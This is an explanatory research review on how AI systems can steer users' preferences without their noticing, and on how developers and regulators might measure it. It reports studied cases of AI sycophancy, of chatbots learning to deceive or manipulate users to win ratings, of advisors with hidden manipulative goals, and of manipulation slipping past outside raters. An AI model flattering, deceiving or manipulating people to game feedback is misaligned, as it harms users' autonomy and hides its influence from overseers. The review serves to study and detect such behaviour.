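Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a modest bias among raters can become a much stronger tendency in a model. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model either agrees or corrects it. In the simplest case, where the reward model gives every agreeing answer one score and every correction another, training has this effect:

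new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

The reward gap is the agreeing answer's score minus the correcting answer's score, and β is how strongly training pushes the model toward high scores. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the kind of reward model described earlier learns a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

Suppose the model agreed 30% of the time before training, so its odds of agreeing were 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. With β = 1, the new odds are 0.43 × 1.5 = 0.64, so it agrees 39% of the time. With β = 5, the new odds are 0.43 × 7.6 = 3.3, so it agrees about 76% of the time, even though raters preferred the correction in 40% of cases.

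Real answers vary in ways this case ignores. According to the full analysis, a few very highly rated sycophantic answers can be enough to increase sycophancy under strong training, even if corrections score better on average. The increase also requires a model that sometimes agrees with false beliefs and sometimes doesn't, because training has little to amplify if the model almost never agrees. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and changed the model's behavior in every setup they tried.

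### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

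OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the training data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made the changes at the same time, the account can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

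Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would in future block a release over such concerns, even when users' ratings were good.

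The trial used the same kind of signal as the training. It measured thumbs up and thumbs down, users' choices between answers, and how they used the product. A model that has learned to earn thumbs up should do well in such a trial, whether or not it gives better advice. The testers may have done better because they regularly compare new models with old ones and knew how OpenAI wanted its models to behave.

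The update is also an example of steering that people caught. By that Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use, including user feedback, that the model was misbehaving. But the model was noticeably sycophantic, and its behavior had changed all at once. Users would have much less to complain about if what they wanted changed gradually.

### Ratings after the outcome

One proposed remedy is to ask for ratings later, when people know how a decision turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained two shopping chatbots on simulated customers' ratings. One learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as the customer discovering that a television lacked the resolution they needed.

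The researchers then tested the chatbots with 200 real people. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about three products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | Returned the product |
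|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one led people into much worse decisions. Ratings given in hindsight showed the difference because customers could check whether the television met a requirement that hadn't changed, even if they hadn't noticed that the chatbot misled them.

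Hindsight would help Nora in the same way if a chatbot falsely told her that a biography had photographs, but not if the app had changed her taste. She would still rate the biographies at 0.9 after the ten days, because she would be judging them by her new preferences. The method of Liang and colleagues assumes that preferences stay fixed. When a preference has changed, a later rating helps only if the person notices the change and objects to it, or if the change has faded by then. Fading is plausible after a single conversation, since less than half of the effect remained after a month in the British persuasion experiments. It is less likely if the app sends Nora another biography every day.

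### Raters from outside the conversation

An outside rater who hasn't spent ten days reading biographies might object to what the app is doing even if Nora doesn't. Outside raters have another advantage, according to Williams and colleagues, because a model usually has no information about them and so can't tailor its answers to a gullible individual. It can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share.

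The raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were outsiders in this sense, and the models still learned to fool them. Outsiders also see only the conversation. Recommending a biography to Nora looks harmless to them if they don't know that she used to prefer novels.

Williams and colleagues tried using another language model as the outsider, to remove harmful conversations from the training data whatever rating the user had given them. This often reduced harmful behavior but didn't eliminate it. In the booking scenario, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage people from making them, which the outside model was less likely to recognize as harmful. Adding ordinary safety data improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests but didn't help much with the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

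With outside raters, the rater has to notice the steering instead of the user. Outside raters work best when the steering is visible in a transcript, such as open encouragement to take drugs. They work less well when the harm lies in what the chatbot left out or in a pattern across many conversations.

### Shorter horizons

Developers can also limit a system's horizon, which is how far into the future training counts approval. If Nora's app is trained to count only the current day's approval, it sends X even if she notices nothing, because 0.6 is higher than 0.4.

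But it works only if she rates each extract before it changes her taste. Suppose reading the biography changes her taste immediately, and she rates it afterwards. The app now gets 0.9 for Y on the first day, so it sends Y even with the shortest possible horizon. Ratings of chatbots are usually of this kind. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbots learned to manipulate people in conversations of only one or two exchanges. Training over up to ten exchanges didn't make them noticeably more harmful, but that training was unstable, so longer horizons may become more dangerous as training methods improve.

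A short horizon can even make some influence worse. Clickbait gets clicks today but loses a site its readers' trust later, and a system with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. According to the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

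Krueger and colleagues tried a different way of keeping systems focused on the present. They rotated their programs among copies of the same environment, so that when a program changed its environment, the next program there got the benefit. This removed most of the unwanted behavior in their simple games but didn't work well in the simulated news service.

### Penalties for shifting preferences

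A developer can also penalize a system for changing people's preferences. In their 2022 simulation of recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues scored each recommendation against three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have developed if shown random recommendations. Recommendations that the user would like only after the system had changed their preferences therefore scored lower.

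| Long-run recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| With the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender with the penalty lost some engagement but served users' other preferences far better. When the researchers estimated the simulated users' preferences from their choices instead of using the known preferences, the recommender without the penalty looked better than it was, but it still ranked below the one with the penalty.

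This approach doesn't rely on users to notice or report a shift, but the developer has to decide what to compare their preferences with, and that choice can change the result. Carroll and colleagues gave the three scores equal weight. For Nora, always sending X scores 6.0 on each, for a total of 18.0. Always sending Y scores 8.5 by her current preferences and 4.0 by her initial ones. The third standard uses a random app that tosses a coin each day. With that app, Nora would probably see a biography within a day or two and come to like biographies anyway, so Y scores an average of 8.0. Y's total is 20.5, so her actual app sends it despite the penalty.

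To reverse this, the developer would have to give Nora's initial preferences more than 2.25 times the weight of each of the others. That would either protect her from manipulation or stop her from discovering a new pleasure, depending on which of the two stories about the biographies is true.

Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower penalty, which lowers the reward for agreeing with a user's false belief just enough that training doesn't make the model more sycophantic. Raters don't have to notice that an answer is flattering them, but someone has to identify which beliefs are false. That is possible for a mistaken calculation. A new liking for biographies isn't true or false, so this penalty can't be used to decide whether the app should have encouraged it.

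## Is feeling free evidence of not having been steered?

A developer who doesn't want to judge whether Nora should have come to like biographies could instead ask her whether she felt free to choose. Her answer is useful only if people feel less free when something has steered them. But magicians have long used forcing in many card tricks, controlling which card a spectator takes while the spectator feels that the choice was free. Psychologists have now tested several forcing techniques.

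### Forced cards

In *Influencing choice without awareness* (Olson, Amlani and colleagues, 2015), a magician approached people on streets and campuses in Vancouver and asked them to pick a card by sight as he flipped through a deck. The flip took about half a second, and he let one card show for longer than the rest. Of 105 people, 103 chose that card. He then asked whether they had felt free to choose any card or influenced, and 91% of the 103 said they had felt free.

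These figures give a rough idea of how much a report of freedom is worth. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone has forced Nora's choice in this way, and that people whose choices nobody has forced always say they felt free. If Nora says she felt free, then:

probability that someone forced her choice = (0.5 × 0.91) / (0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.48

Her answer lowers the probability from 50% to 48%. Even this is generous, because people sometimes feel influenced when nobody has influenced them.

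*Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?* (Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues, 2013) compared forced and unforced choices. A magician tried two forces on each of 31 people, and each force worked about half the time. When one failed, he produced the chosen card by sleight of hand, so the trick still seemed to work. On a scale from 0 (free) to 1 (forced), people gave an average rating of 0.14 when the force had worked and 0.11 when it hadn't, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

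Magicians also have other ways to force a choice. In *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) laid four cards in a row because right-handed people tend to take the one that is easiest to reach. In *Influencing choices with conversational primes*, they tested a routine in which the performer's words and gestures hint at the three of diamonds. In *The Magician's Choice*, Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn studied the equivoque, in which the magician asks a spectator to touch two of four cards. He keeps or removes those two, whichever leaves the card he wants on the table, then does the same with the remaining pair.

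| Force | People | Got the forced card | Expected by chance | Reported freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One card shown for longer | 105 | 98% | About 2% | 91% of those who chose it felt free |
| Easiest card to reach | 100 | 55% | 25% | No detectable difference from people who took other cards |
| Hints in words and gestures | 90 | 18% | About 2% | 84 out of 100, compared with 80 for people who chose other cards |
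| Equivoque | 97 | 100% | 25% | 80 out of 100 |

Weakening an influence on people's choices doesn't necessarily make them feel freer. When the experimenter asked people to "choose a card, and then push it" instead of asking them only to push a card, fewer took the one that was easiest to reach. Pailhès and Kuhn reported in a later review that the share fell from 60% to 35%. Yet the change in wording made no detectable difference to how free people said they felt.

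People do notice strong forcing. Shalom and colleagues also showed 20 people videos of a magician flipping through a deck. When a card was visible for between 120 and 200 milliseconds, people became up to ten times more likely to choose it but felt no less free. Above 200 milliseconds, they chose it even more often but reported feeling forced. Someone comparing a person's ratings of how free they felt in one forced and one unforced choice would correctly identify the forced one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A developer who penalized an AI system only when users felt pushed might therefore train it to push them gently enough that they don't notice.

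### What people mean by "free"

Some of the people who said they felt free knew roughly why they had picked their card. Olson and colleagues asked 61 of those who chose the forced card for their reasons, and 19 said that it was the only card they had seen clearly or that it had stood out. Only ten people in the whole study who chose the forced card denied feeling free, so at least nine of the 19 identified roughly the right cause and still called the choice free. They may have meant only that nobody had stopped them from choosing another card.

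The same ambiguity appears in the equivoque, where a person can correctly report acting freely and still be wrong about what the action achieved. Participants were free to touch any card, so a freedom rating of 80 isn't a mistake. But when asked how much impact their choices had on the card they ended up with, they answered 53 out of 100 on average, although the true impact was zero.

Card choices are a limited model of steering by AI. Few people care which card they get, and several of Olson's participants said afterward that they had felt nervous or pressured, so some may have said only out of politeness that they felt free. People can also be steered to a card without coming to prefer it. Pailhès and colleagues used the equivoque to assign people an imaginary holiday in Paris, and those people rated Paris no higher than people the experimenter had openly assigned to it.

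### Questionnaires about control

Researchers who study AI systems often measure a user's sense of agency, which *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) defines as the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their outcomes. According to *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), there are also indirect measures, such as people's estimates of the time between an action and its result, but recent work has questioned whether these predict anything useful about users.

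Most studies use questionnaires. The examples below come from three 2026 studies. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* covers a video-style feed with AI guidance, *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* covers AI help in preparing for a negotiation, and *More Isn't Always Better* covers advice from several AI systems at once.

| What the researchers ask about | How a user whom the system has steered could answer |
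|---|---|
| "I felt in control of the browsing direction" | Yes, because she chose what to open |
| "The final content mix reflected my intentions" | Yes, if the feed has changed her intentions |
| Whether the work reflected the person's own reasoning | Yes, if she reasoned from a suggestion she had accepted |
| "Did you feel that the AI guided your opinion?" | Yes, but only if she noticed |

The last question is the most useful because it is directly about influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people got advice from an AI that was either tailored to their context or not. Tailoring changed their decisions and raised their average rating of the AI's influence from 4.46 to 5.20. It had no detectable effect on seven other ratings, including trust in the AI and the quality of its answers. Asking people about influence can therefore reveal an effect that doesn't show up in approval ratings.

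The difference was modest, at 0.41 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, someone with tailored advice would report more influence than someone without it about 61% of the time, much like the people who watched the card videos. That is enough to compare two versions of a product across thousands of users, but far too little to tell whether the AI influenced a particular user. People may also have reported more influence because they noticed the advice was personal, rather than because they sensed its effect on their decision.

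Ratings of manipulation can even be higher for the system that influences people less. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the same chatbot shifted attitudes by 6.3 points out of 100 among people who saw its aim and instructions, and by 13.1 among people who saw only a label saying that it was an AI. Yet the people who saw the instructions rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale. A company trying to minimize perceived manipulation would therefore have hidden the instructions, which would have roughly doubled the chatbot's influence.

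Politeness might have a similar effect. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), people felt that polite chatbot messages threatened their freedom less than blunt ones did, and rated the polite messages as more persuasive. But these ratings only show how persuasive the messages seemed, and people can misjudge that.

If researchers don't ask about influence, few people bring it up. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with an AI agent. In emotional situations, such as a conflict with someone, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases when the agent had hidden manipulative goals, compared with 13% when it was neutral. In their feedback, only 8% to 10% of those with a manipulative agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Between 76% and 86% called the agent helpful, compared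 with 87% of those with the neutral agent. More people might have voiced suspicions if the researchers had asked.

### Preferring the AI's version of one's opinion

A stricter test than feeling in control is whether a person accepts the result as their own after looking at it closely. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave 1,501 British adults three political proposals each. For each proposal, participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI model used one of these to write its own paragraph, which participants then edited until it reflected their opinion.

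Participants edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, and mostly made small changes. In 63.0% of 4,503 cases they preferred the AI's version to their own, and in 52.1% of those they said it was because it reflected their opinion better. So in about a third of all cases, participants said the AI had expressed their opinion better than they had.

Other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing an AI had been involved. On 100-point scales, the AI-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident than the writers' own paragraphs did. This comparison left out cases where writers preferred their own version. Writers generally said they didn't want AI to make their political views seem more extreme.

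The writers may not have noticed the difference. But some may have been right that the AI's version was more accurate, because a person can hold a strong opinion and express it weakly. The AI raised apparent confidence most for writers whose own paragraphs sounded least confident, which would fit this explanation. A fairer test of accuracy would compare readers' impressions with the agreement rating each writer gave at the start. Unlike the experiments with biased writing assistants, the study also doesn't show that anyone's opinion changed.

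Röttger and colleagues studied another 669 writers and warned some of them about such distortions, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no detectable effect on how often people edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it. The researchers conclude that ignorance of the distortions probably doesn't explain the preference. That seems too strong, because the warnings were general. Like the warnings about biased writing assistants, they didn't show writers what had changed in their own paragraphs.

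Generating several paragraphs and picking the one that seemed closest to the writer's own stance reduced the increase in extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but people then preferred the AI's version 48.8% of the time, down from 58.9%. The selected paragraphs also sounded less clear and confident, which may be why people liked them less. Either way, a developer who chose the method that writers preferred more often would have chosen the one that distorted their views more.

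### Endorsing a preference and accepting its history

Some philosophers think that endorsing a preference makes it one's own. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it, in which case the craving moves him against his will. Gerald Dworkin similarly described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's preferences and accept or try to change them. On these views, Nora's new taste for biographies is her own if she endorses it on reflection.

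This test can catch some unwanted shifts. If the reading app has hooked Nora on celebrity gossip but she still thinks gossip is a waste of time, she will wish she didn't want it. But if the app has also changed her idea of what is worth reading, she will judge her new taste by her new standards and approve of it. A shift can also pass the test without changing her standards. Nora never had anything against biographies, so she has no reason to reject a preference for them, however she acquired it. Many of the choices a shopping chatbot could steer are like this.

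John Christman proposed in 1991 that a preference's history matters too. Roughly, a preference is autonomous if the person didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention to it. That judgment must also be free of influences that undermine self-reflection. Nora might enjoy biographies but still object that the app kept sending them because they raised her ratings. Her preference could then fail Christman's test even though it passes Frankfurt's.

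Christman's test is harder to apply, because once Nora likes biographies, she may no longer mind how she came to like them. Asking her before she uses the app whether she would accept this kind of influence would avoid the problem, but only if someone could describe the influence in advance.

A defender of endorsement can reply that everyone's preferences come from influences they didn't choose, such as parents, schools and the books at home. If that were enough to make a preference someone else's, nobody would have any of their own. Frankfurt accepted that even deliberately manipulated preferences can be a person's own, holding that what matters is how people relate to their desires now. Dworkin was more cautious, and in earlier work required that manipulation or deception not have distorted people's reflection on their desires, so part of a preference's history still matters.

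Frankfurt's reply reasonably answers whose preference it is, but whether the app steered Nora is a separate question about causes. Frankfurt could agree that the app gave her a taste for biographies and that the taste is now fully hers. So even if endorsement is enough for autonomy, it isn't evidence that nobody steered her.

### What the rules would require

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure that people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Compliance is easy to check, but the rule does little against persuasion. In the experiment on disclosure, 98% to 99% of participants knew they were talking to an AI even without a label, and the label did not reduce the chatbot's effect.

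Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's rational agency, and treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Under the constitution, whether a user's reliance on Claude is acceptable depends partly on whether the user would endorse it on reflection.

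Checking the method requires transcripts, and perhaps evidence of why the model answered as it did. A researcher could check the other two by telling users exactly how the model influenced them and recording whether they object. Some people in the e-book experiment gave up their book after such an explanation. But this test can't detect a shift that has also changed what people object to. A model may also steer people through habits it picked up in training, without representing that influence as something to disclose.

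OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, makes human agency one of five central values in its October 2026 revision and treats people's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what they value. Relying on instructions is closest to an endorsement test and has the same weakness. After ten days with the app, Nora may ask for more biographies, and following her instruction would respect the preference the app gave her. To find out whether she would have wanted them without the app, someone would need to compare her with people who hadn't used it. Versions from 2025 also told models not to pursue an agenda of their own through selective emphasis or omission, which an auditor can look for in a transcript without asking the user anything.

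Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act depends on what the person would otherwise have decided. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken". The decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Act's preamble also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. The ban can apply even if the company didn't intend this effect. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 mention that a system may learn to manipulate because manipulation can lead to better human feedback.

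The best evidence for such a case would be a randomized comparison like the one in the e-book experiment. The guidelines require only a plausible causal link, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove what any one customer would have done otherwise. But the harm must be significant, which rules out many cases. A chatbot that talks a third of its customers into a different free e-book would probably be legal, and so would an app that slowly shifted Nora's preference from novels to biographies.

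## Which behavioral measures detect a shift that people do not report?

The AI Act's ban depends on what a customer would otherwise have decided, which she usually can't say. Researchers can estimate it without relying on her word. They compare people's choices or ratings with an estimate of what those people would have done without the AI system. The right comparison is hard to find, and what the same people chose before using the system isn't enough.

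### Changes that would have happened anyway

People's answers change for reasons unrelated to AI. In an experiment in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), 30.1% of the people who reflected on a policy with an AI's help changed their rating of it on a seven-point scale, compared with 23.0% of those who used a static version of the exercise and 17.4% of the control group. Someone who compared only the AI group's ratings before and after would attribute all of the 30.1% to the AI, although the difference from the control group was only 12.7 percentage points.

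Practice can also change people's answers. In Glickman and Sharot's study, participants first judged sets of faces on their own, before seeing any AI's answers. The share of sets they called sad fell from 52.2% in the first block of trials to 49.2% in later blocks. If the researchers had used only the first block as their baseline, they would have underestimated the AI's later effect by about three percentage points.

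Another problem is regression to the mean. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, because part of the first answer came from mood or chance. Suppose that people's average support for a higher fuel tax is 5 out of 10, and that their ratings on two occasions correlate at 0.8. If the average and the spread stay the same, people who first gave the tax a 9 will on average give it:

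5 + 0.8 × (9 − 5) = 8.2

A company that studied how its chatbot affected the tax's strongest supporters would see their support drop by 0.8, even if the chatbot never mentioned tax.

Asking people for their opinion can also change what they say later. Nora may never have thought about fuel tax until she took a survey on it, and may then spend a week reading about it. Or she may feel committed to her first answer and resist the chatbot's arguments more than she otherwise would.

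A control group that answers the same questions at the same times solves most of these problems, because its members drift, practice and regress too. Researchers subtract its change from the change among the system's users:

effect = (after − before) with the system − (after − before) without it

The subtraction doesn't correct for commitment, which changes how strongly the chatbot affects people. To check for this effect, researchers can ask only a random half of each group the first question.

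### Withholding the system from some people

A holdout group consists of users randomly assigned not to receive a system or feature. Comparing their choices with those of users who received it can reveal a shift that nobody noticed or remembers. Suppose a company gives Nora's reading app to a random half of the 40,000 people on its waiting list, and three months later offers everyone a free book, either a novel or a biography. If 46% of the people with the app choose the biography, compared with 40% of those without it, the app has raised that share by about six percentage points.

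The company needs an outcome it can measure in both groups. Ratings inside the app won't work, because the holdout group has none. The company also has to keep track of people who leave. If users who dislike biographies delete the app and ignore the free book, the remaining users will seem fonder of biographies even if nobody's preferences changed. If people in the holdout group get their recommendations from a similar app, the difference between the groups will shrink, even though both apps may be shifting preferences.

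Because many people already use AI systems, some researchers study what happens when the system is taken away. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which a randomly chosen group gave up AI for a time. Two weeks after the break ended, 442 participants answered a survey, and 326 shared records of how much they used ChatGPT, so the researchers did not have to rely only on people's impressions of their own habits. People who had taken the break still reported using AI less than the control group did. The records also showed less use, but that difference could have been due to chance.

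Outside researchers can run an experiment like this without a company's help, but it can miss the most lasting shifts. If Nora still prefers biographies after deleting the app, she will make the same choices as people who kept it, and comparing them will suggest that the app had no effect.

### How many people a comparison needs

An experiment can easily miss a real shift if it has too few participants. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups is:

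n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the size of the shift in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size d (80% power). Because d is squared, detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many people.

Kalla measured an effect of 0.36 standard deviations for one open conversation and 0.034 for eight weeks with a covert chatbot.

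open conversation: 15.68 / 0.36² ≈ 121 people per group

covert chatbot: 15.68 / 0.034² ≈ 13,600 people per group

Recording attitudes beforehand reduces these numbers, because researchers can then account for the differences between people that existed all along. If the earlier attitude correlates with the later one at r, the required number falls by a factor of 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, the covert chatbot requires:

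13,600 × (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 4,900 people per group

Kalla's experiment had 3,160 people in three groups. If the groups were equal and the correlation was 0.8, it had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.07 or more. Unless his measurements were more precise than this assumes, his estimate of 0.034 is good evidence that the average effect was small, but only a rough measure of its size.

A company with ten million users can get a holdout group of 5,000 by withholding a feature from one user in 2,000. An outside researcher has to recruit almost 10,000 people, pay them, and keep them in the study until it ends. Companies can therefore detect small shifts that most outside researchers can't, and they also decide whether to look for those shifts and whether to publish what they find.

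### Reordering social media feeds

Outside researchers can run some of these experiments with the user's permission but without the platform's cooperation. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how a browser extension can intercept the posts a platform sends to someone's computer and reorder them before they appear on the screen.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method with 1,256 Americans on X during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party. For a week, the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's. Each group had its own control group with unaltered feeds.

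People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more of them ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Neither change made a detectable difference to how often people reposted or liked posts, so a company that tracked only reposts and likes would probably have missed the shift.

Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the extension had affected people's experience on X. Almost three-quarters (74.2%) said they hadn't noticed any impact, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. This is weaker evidence of unawareness than it seems, because it includes the control groups, whose feeds were in their usual order. The question was also about people's experience on X rather than their feelings about the other party, and someone could notice fewer angry posts without realizing that her feelings had changed,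 or the reverse.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test. They assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five new algorithms that re-ranked their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months. Four of the algorithms were meant to reduce hostility between the parties, and the fifth to increase people's knowledge of the news.

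On average, the new algorithms reduced hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The true effect might be larger, because the extension couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. A company that chose its algorithm based on those reports alone would have kept the old one.

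An experiment that did not record attitudes beforehand would need about 21,500 people per group to detect a shift of 0.027. Stray and colleagues did record them, and pooled the five algorithms, but 16,823 people answered the first survey and only 3,739 answered the last. With so few answers, an experiment would often miss an effect this small, and experiments that do find one tend to overestimate it. An outside researcher who needed 9,800 people at the end and lost participants at the same rate would have to start with about 44,000.

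The researchers found no sign that people with altered feeds were more likely to drop out than others. This matters more than the number who left, because a comparison can still be valid when many people drop out, as long as similar people leave each group.

### Preferences recorded in advance

Ratings recorded before people use the system reduce the number of people needed, and can also show whose preferences shifted and in which direction. The researcher should never show people these ratings again. If Nora sees that she rated the biography 4 last month, she may repeat the 4 to seem consistent. The choice blindness experiments suggest that even a false record can influence her if she believes it is hers. The AI system shouldn't have access to the ratings either, since it could use them to tailor its arguments.

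Sabour and colleagues used such ratings to compare two AI advisors that had hidden goals with a neutral one. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), participants rated four options before and after talking to an advisor. The researchers designed one option to be the best for the situation and the others to be worse, such as a product that locks the buyer into a subscription.

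In the financial decisions, which included choosing a fitness tracker, the two advisors with hidden goals raised the share of people who preferred a worse option by up to 38 percentage points. These advisors were called helpful by 86.8% and 78.9% of people, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. The lower ratings suggest that some users sensed a problem, but a company would have little reason to investigate an advisor that about four in five customers found helpful.

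Researchers can also miss a shift if they take the second measurement too late. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people spent up to ten minutes talking with an AI that acted as a thinking partner without naming any values or arguing for a side. Compared with people who read the AI's points without talking to it, they gave more priority to values that concern oneself rather than others, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The shift faded quickly.

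Researchers who measured only right after the conversation would have mistaken this for a lasting change of values, and those who measured only much later would have missed it. Either result would be misleading if Nora makes an important decision during the conversation, because the decision can have permanent effects even if the shift is temporary. Researchers should therefore measure at least twice, or at the moment people have to decide.

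Earlier ratings are an imperfect baseline, even with a control group. Nora may remember her first rating, or the system may have changed how she uses the scale, as can happen when a website shows people false star ratings. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recording what people do as well as what they say.

### Choices that cost something

A choice with real stakes, such as the offer of a book or a dollar in the e-book experiment, gives people a reason to act on what they want. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person, and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither detectably changed how much they decided to give.

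So people can like an AI's advice without acting differently because of it. But with about 150 people in each group, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a shift only if the shift was roughly 0.32 standard deviations or more. It could have missed an effect as large as that of the biased writing assistants.

Google DeepMind built stakes into the harmful manipulation test it used to evaluate its model Gemini 3 Pro. It published the first results when it released the model in late 2025, and the full method in 2026 in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The 10,101 participants, from the UK, the US and India, gave an opinion on a public policy, divided imaginary money between two investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements.

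Participants first recorded their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Two groups then discussed the subject with the model, which had a secret instruction to push one side. The model was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, with one group and not to deceive people in the other. The control group read cards that favored one side. Everyone then gave their view again and faced two decisions with apparent consequences, such as whether to sign a petition and whether to give up part of a bonus.

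| Subject | Effect on views, compared with the cards | Effect on actions, compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the model changed more views | More people would sign a petition, with no detectable difference in donations |
| Investments | Both versions changed more views | More people invested their bonus |
| Food supplements | The manipulative version reversed more views | No detectable difference |

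Views and actions didn't always change together, so a test that measured only one could have missed an effect. But the petition result partly depends on the change in views. Participants saw only a petition that matched their final view, so they could sign one for the model's side only if they had ended up on that side.

The manipulative version used at least one of the listed tactics in 30.3% of its answers about policy, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Yet the two versions often had similar effects on people, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. A company can't rely on counting manipulative phrases in transcripts to measure how strongly a model influences people.

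The cards were also one-sided, which makes the test strict. It measures how much more a conversation with the model influences people than biased reading does, so it would miss any influence the two share. To measure the model's whole effect, a company would need another group that saw balanced information or none.

People can also change what they do without changing what they want, as Nora would if a chatbot falsely told her that the novel was out of print. Researchers can check for this by correcting her belief and letting her choose again. Low stakes are another problem, because people who care little about a dollar may make the same choice whatever they think of the book.

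### Choices after the AI is gone

If an AI system has changed a person's own judgment, and not just persuaded them to follow its advice, the change should remain when they decide without the AI. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* with an invented medical task. Participants looked at images of cells in two colors and used the more common color to decide whether the patient had a disease. Some also saw an AI's recommendation, which was always wrong when 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light.

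In the second experiment, 199 people judged 60 images and then another 25 without the AI. The table shows how often they got the 40/60 images wrong.

| | First stage | Second stage, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI in the first stage | 35% | 18% |
| Never had the AI | 6% | 5% |

About half of the errors disappeared when the researchers switched the AI off, which suggests that people had made them by following its recommendations. Participants kept making the rest on their own. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only slightly without the AI, from 37% to 33%.

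Vicente and Matute also included images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer and had never been judged by the AI. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 of the five images in line with its bias, compared with 2.2 for people who had not. Classifying these images is closer to a question of taste, since the instructions gave people no reason to choose either answer.

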